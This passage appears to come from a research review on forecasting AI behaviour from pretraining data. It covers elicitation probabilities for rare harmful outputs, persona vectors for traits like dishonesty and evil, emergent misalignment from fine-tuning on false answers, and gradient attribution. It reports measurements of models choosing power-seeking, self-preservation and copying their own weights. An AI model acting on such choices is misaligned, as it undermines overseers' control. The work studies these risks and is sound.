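### Elicitation probabilities and rare behaviours

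Comparing only two answers misses other wordings, and summing the probability of every wording would solve this. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour, however the model words it. They estimate it by sampling many replies, which takes a lot of compute, or approximate it with the probability of one harmful sentence or of a key word in that sentence.

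Even when an ordinary test finds nothing, many tiny probabilities can add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one such reply is almost certain. The chance of at least one among *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

To forecast the worst prompt in a large set, they use the straight-line extrapolation described earlier, with the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then

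ln(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b,

with *a* and *b* fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore adds the same amount to the highest expected score. The table gives an invented example in which it adds 0.5.

| Prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected score, ψ | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Elicitation probability (%) | 0.06 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 19 |

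A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would find none with more than a 1% chance of producing harmful output, but could forecast that a set of 100,000 would include one with a 19% chance.

Across all tests of specific harmful outputs, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. The tests included two base models, so the main method does not depend on post-training.

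Most of these results use the probability of one sentence, so they share the weakness of answer gaps. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked whether each contained a key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three out of four cases. The researchers also forecast misaligned answers to two-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying the model's own weights, over many different system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than the other.

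Sampling becomes impractical when the probability is extremely low. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied single-token outputs that appear on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Importance sampling worked best. This method searches for inputs likely to produce the output, then gives each one a lower weight to correct for the search. They tested it only on transformers with one to four layers and on inputs made of independently drawn tokens, which are far simpler than real prompts.

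In principle, a developer could fit the straight line separately for each mixture and compare the forecasts. The forecasts could differ even for two models that never misbehave on 400 prompts. But each line depends on only ten prompts, and seed variance would add to the error, so the method would detect only large differences between mixtures.

### Which tests each metric has passed

| Metric | Outcome | Spread | Ranking | Sufficiency | Persistence |
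|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability or BPB of the correct answer | Capabilities | Passed on most benchmarks | Passed on most benchmarks | Untested | Weak, with only training length varied |
| rBridge | Reasoning benchmarks | Not reported | Passed | Passed on four of five benchmarks, for one new corpus | Passed, with only training length varied |
| Weighted top-five measure | Capabilities | Not reported | Passed | Untested | Untested |
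| Few-shot scores | Capabilities | Not reported | Passed on some benchmarks | Untested | Partly passed |
| Choice between two written actions | Misaligned choices | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly passed |
| First-word gap | Refusal | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Elicitation probability | Misuse, misaligned choices | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The entry for misaligned choices refers to the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The proxy separated models trained with alignment documents from those trained without them, but it did not correctly rank the models trained with them. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions to measure the outcome after post-training, so it does not show whether the proxy predicts free-form replies.

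No known study has run any of the four tests across pretraining mixtures for refusal, honesty or self-description in free-form replies. Refusal would take the least work to test first. Researchers could calculate answer gaps in the public DataDecide base models and compare them with the refusal rates that Chang and colleagues measured after post-training, which would test spread, ranking and persistence together. The proxy could be useful without being very accurate, since even measuring refusal directly in one finished model per recipe ranks almost a quarter of pairs of recipes wrongly.

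Answer probabilities may be a better proxy for self-description than for refusal. There are only a few ways to name a developer, so the probability of "OpenAI" after "I was created by" should be close to how often the model gives that name in the same context.

Honesty is harder to measure with answer probabilities, because the honest answer depends on what each model believes. Researchers would first have to establish each model's belief, as Ren and colleagues do, and then compare the probability that the model states that belief under pressure with the probability that it contradicts it.

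## Proxy metrics read from activations and from the training text

Measuring answer probabilities still requires training a model on every mixture. With a measure calculated from the training text alone, a developer could score each domain once and then compare any number of mixtures without training a model on each. The main candidates use a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers produces for each token. Nearly all the evidence for these measures comes from fine-tuning.

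### Persona vectors and projections

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty. To find it, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and average the activations over each set of replies. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = h₊ − h₋.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token, instead of thousands. If the average activation is (5, 2) for replies with the trait and (1, −1) for replies without it, then the difference v is (4, 3), which has length 5. To project a text onto v, we multiply its average activation by v entry by entry, add the results and divide by the length of v. A text with an average activation of (2, 1) has a projection of (2 × 4 + 1 × 3)/5 = 2.2. The average projection is 5.2 for replies with the trait and 0.2 for replies without it, so this text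 is somewhat closer to the replies without the trait.

Researchers can score a model this way by projecting its replies to neutral questions, or score a corpus by running its text through an existing model and averaging the projections. The projection difference refines the corpus score by subtracting the projection of the model's own reply to the same prompt. If that reply has a projection of 1.9, the text above scores only 0.3, because it shows little more of the trait than the model already does.

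*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced these tools. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), it found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. Measuring that movement requires fine-tuning the model first, so it does not save any training. *Persona Vectors* also proposed projecting the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning, which would save training.

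### How early the vectors appear

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex as, for example, cruel or kind, and the model continued the text. To test a vector, they added it to a model's activations, and a judge model scored the trait in the output from 0 to 100. Adding random directions did not raise the scores.

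The first usable vectors came from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the training run. The evil vector from that checkpoint raised the checkpoint's own evil score by 9.7 points, compared with 16.5 points in the final base model. The table shows how far vectors from base checkpoints raised the finished assistant's scores.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite |
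|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 trillion tokens | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| 5.93 trillion tokens | 8.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Final base model | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 |

The paper concludes that vectors from very early in training still steer the finished assistant. That is fair for sycophancy, but the earliest evil vector changed the evil score by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant effect that is negligible in practice. At the same strength, the assistant's own vectors raised evil by 19.4 points and sycophancy by 20.1. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training also had little effect on the assistant.

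A developer comparing mixtures would extract a new vector from each partly trained model, so weak transfer to the assistant need not rule the method out. The compute would also be manageable, since training 38 models of this size on 12.6 billion tokens each would take about 8% as many tokens as one full run. However, the method still lacks evidence that it can predict how often the finished model shows the trait without steering. Steering experiments show only that pushing a model in some direction changes its behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not test prediction because they followed only one mixture per model family. Very small proxy models may not work, because extraction requires fluent text that clearly shows the trait.

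### Projections of 20 corpora

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness in each domain. As the mathematics answers got more wrong, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. To test whether projections could have predicted this, they ran all 20 corpora through a smaller Qwen model before any fine-tuning.

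Within each domain, the projection onto the dishonesty vector rose as the answers became more wrong, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 1.00. Each correlation uses only five corpora, and random rankings of five items reach 0.70 about 12% of the time, but all four domains agree, which is fairly convincing. Across all 20 corpora, however, the correlation between the dishonesty projection and measured misalignment was only 0.05. The domains start from different levels; sports answers, for example, had negative projections even when very wrong.

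This is a serious obstacle for data mixtures, where increasing one domain's share always reduces another's. Suppose mildly wrong trivia has an average projection of 0.3 and very wrong sports answers average −0.5. Replacing half of the trivia with the sports answers lowers the mixture's average from 0.3 to −0.1, so it looks more honest even though its answers are more wrong. The domains of a pretraining corpus, such as code, fiction and academic papers, probably differ even more in their baseline projections.

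One remedy is to subtract the projection of a matched control, such as correct answers to the same questions, but GitHub has no obvious matched control. The projection difference uses the model's own continuation as the control, which is available for any text, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes pretraining domains comparable. Another option is to project onto a different trait. Projection onto Machiavellianism correlated at 0.78 with misalignment across all 20 corpora, though a developer would have had to know in advance which trait to use.

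In a second experiment, the researchers built two datasets for each of 12 facts, both asserting the same falsehood, for instance that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. For the first dataset, they told the model writing the answers to answer incorrectly. For the second, they gave it a coherent description of a world where the claim was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar projections on all eight traits. Projections therefore fail the sufficiency test here. Checking the text did not help either, as the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets.

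A measure based on answer probabilities did better. The lower the probability the original model assigned to the training answers relative to the correct ones, the more misaligned it became after training, with correlations above 0.8 in every domain on one set of test questions. The slopes were also similar across domains, unlike those for the projections. But the measure requires a known correct answer, and most pretraining text has none.

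### Simulating training with average activations

A developer may need to know how often a model will show a behaviour, which a projection score doesn't give. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a dataset's activations and add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The predicted rate is the share of replies that show the behaviour. The method took about 450 seconds for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

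| Outcome (% of replies) | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite animal is the panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Favourite place is the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Favourite leader is Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Favourite place is New York | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Unsafe, after instructions with safety topics | 40.8 | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| Unsafe, after instructions without safety topics | 40.8 | 52.1 | 44.9 |
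| Unsafe, after secure code | 40.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 |
| Unsafe, after insecure code | 40.8 | 44.9 | 45.4 |

The first two predictions are impressive because the training examples for the preferences looked unrelated to pandas or the UK. The Reagan prediction has the right direction but is far too low, and the New York prediction has the wrong direction. On the four safety outcomes, the average error is 4.0 points, hardly better than the 4.2 points from predicting no change. The researchers also tried several multiples of the average activation and reported the best result, so a real forecast would probably be less accurate. They did not test datasets that mix biased examples with normal ones.

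### Text that resembles a trait may not teach it

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied text closer to pretraining data. It scored one million web documents from the Olmo 3 mix on 23 features that can make a model misaligned when it is steered towards them. A feature is a direction much like a persona vector, but a separate network finds it by breaking activations into simpler parts. The highest-scoring documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces.

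Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. It did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers turned documents into tidy replies to prompts. The highest rate of misaligned replies was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent replies almost a third of the time. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents was more effective, producing 10.4% misaligned replies in one model, compared with 4.0% for synthetic pairs based on random documents.

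Both the content and the form of the text therefore mattered. Web text is unusual data for fine-tuning an assistant, so the same documents might have a larger effect in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues did not have the compute to test this. Until someone does, a domain's high score on a trait is weak evidence that adding that domain to the mixture would produce the trait.

### Attribution with gradients

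Training data attribution estimates how training on a document changes the model. It uses the gradient, which lists how the loss on the document would change if each parameter changed slightly. A training step moves the parameters against the gradient. Suppose a step on one document would raise one parameter by 0.02 and lower another by 0.01. If a measure of behaviour rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and 1 per unit of the second, the document should raise the measure by 0.02 × 3 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.05.

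Influence functions add a correction for curvature, meaning how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where φ is the measure of behaviour, L(z) is the loss on document *z*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The measure has to be smooth, so researchers usually use the probability of a particular reply instead of a refusal rate. This brings back the problem that one wording represents many. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace φ with the model's projection onto a persona vector, which is less tied to any one wording.

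They tested the method on four fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. They scored every example, then retrained the model without the highest-scoring ones. Concept Influence reduced the evil trait more than ordinary influence functions did. Plain projections were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on flawed mathematics solutions, where the link between data and behaviour is least obvious.

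| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Projection | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures leave out the calculation of H⁻¹, which takes a lot of compute for big models. Scoring domains rather than single documents would need only a sample from each domain. For 1,000 examples from each of 24 domains, projection would take about 23 minutes and Concept Influence almost eight hours, if the texts were as short as these.

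Gradient methods can also take much less compute. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) drops the curvature correction, compresses the gradients and uses only the last four blocks of the network. This method processed 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Removing the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe replies lowered the success rate of a jailbreak attack by up to 22%. However, the scores only rank examples, and they do not always transfer from one model to another.

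### Adding up scores over a mixture

To turn document scores into a prediction for a mixture, a developer can average them within each domain and add up the averages. If s̄ᵢ is the average score per token in domain *i*, and the run has *R* tokens, then

predicted change = R · Σᵢ wᵢs̄ᵢ.

As with regression coefficients, only the differences between domains matter, and these differences are exactly what the projections in *Knowingly Wrong* got wrong.

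Such a sum adds nothing to a regression that already contains every mixture weight, because it is a weighted sum of them. But it could replace the weights. With 24 domains, the regression would then need one coefficient instead of 23, and researchers could fit it with far fewer runs.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used sums of this kind for pretraining in *TiKMiX*. They calculated each domain's influence on validation tasks from its combined gradient, multiplied these influences by the mixture weights, and compared the totals with the benchmark scores of one-billion-parameter models trained on ten mixtures. The correlation was 0.79, but with only ten mixtures the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.95. This is the only test of summed scores on pretraining mixtures found so far, and it measured capabilities rather than other kinds of behaviour.

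The sum assumes that a document has the same effect regardless of what else the model reads, how much similar text it has already seen, and when it reads the document. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that domains can interact, and a second version of their method fits LightGBM to the influence scores of whole mixtures. This may not help much, because the gradient of a mixture's loss at a fixed checkpoint is exactly the weighted sum of the domains' gradients, so most interactions appear only as training changes the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues did find that domains' influence changes during training and differs between model sizes, and they recalculated it every 200 billion tokens.

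The assumption that effects add up fails when learning has a threshold. Each of Gu and colleagues' biographies would probably have had a favourable gradient even where the models learned none of them. The assumption also fails when effects saturate, as with Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents. It can fail after later training, because gradients from a base model would not have shown the benefit of 4chan data after DPO. Traits can also interfere with each other, as *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found when it combined persona vectors in pairs. Additivity is safer for small changes to a mixture, and on the log-odds scale, where the effects of Tice and colleagues' two changes came close to adding up.

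### Comparison with answer probabilities

| | Answer probabilities | Projection of a model's replies | Projection of training text | Gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models to train | One per mixture | One per mixture | None | None |
| Cost of measuring | One pass per answer | Writing replies, and a new vector for each model | One pass over a sample of text | Up to 20 times that of projection, plus H⁻¹ |
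| Comparable between models | Yes, with one tokenizer | Only roughly | Yes, with one reference model | Yes, with one reference model |
| Evidence across pretraining mixtures | 25 corpora for capabilities, a few mixtures for misaligned choices | None | None | Ten mixtures for capabilities |

Separately trained models do not share a coordinate system for their activations, so a persona vector from one generally can't be used in another. Each model needs its own vector, and a poor vector makes a trait look weaker than it is. For example, a vector at 60 degrees to the ideal direction registers only half of any shift along that direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted for evil in three ways and got vectors more than 60 degrees apart, although all three steered the model. Using identical prompts for every mixture would help, but some models would still produce cleaner vectors than others.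 Answer probabilities are easier to compare across models because they are already on a common scale.

Scores computed from the training text avoid this problem by using the same reference model for every mixture. But they cannot predict differences between training runs on the same mixture, which accounted for about half of the variance in refusal among Chang and colleagues' assistants.
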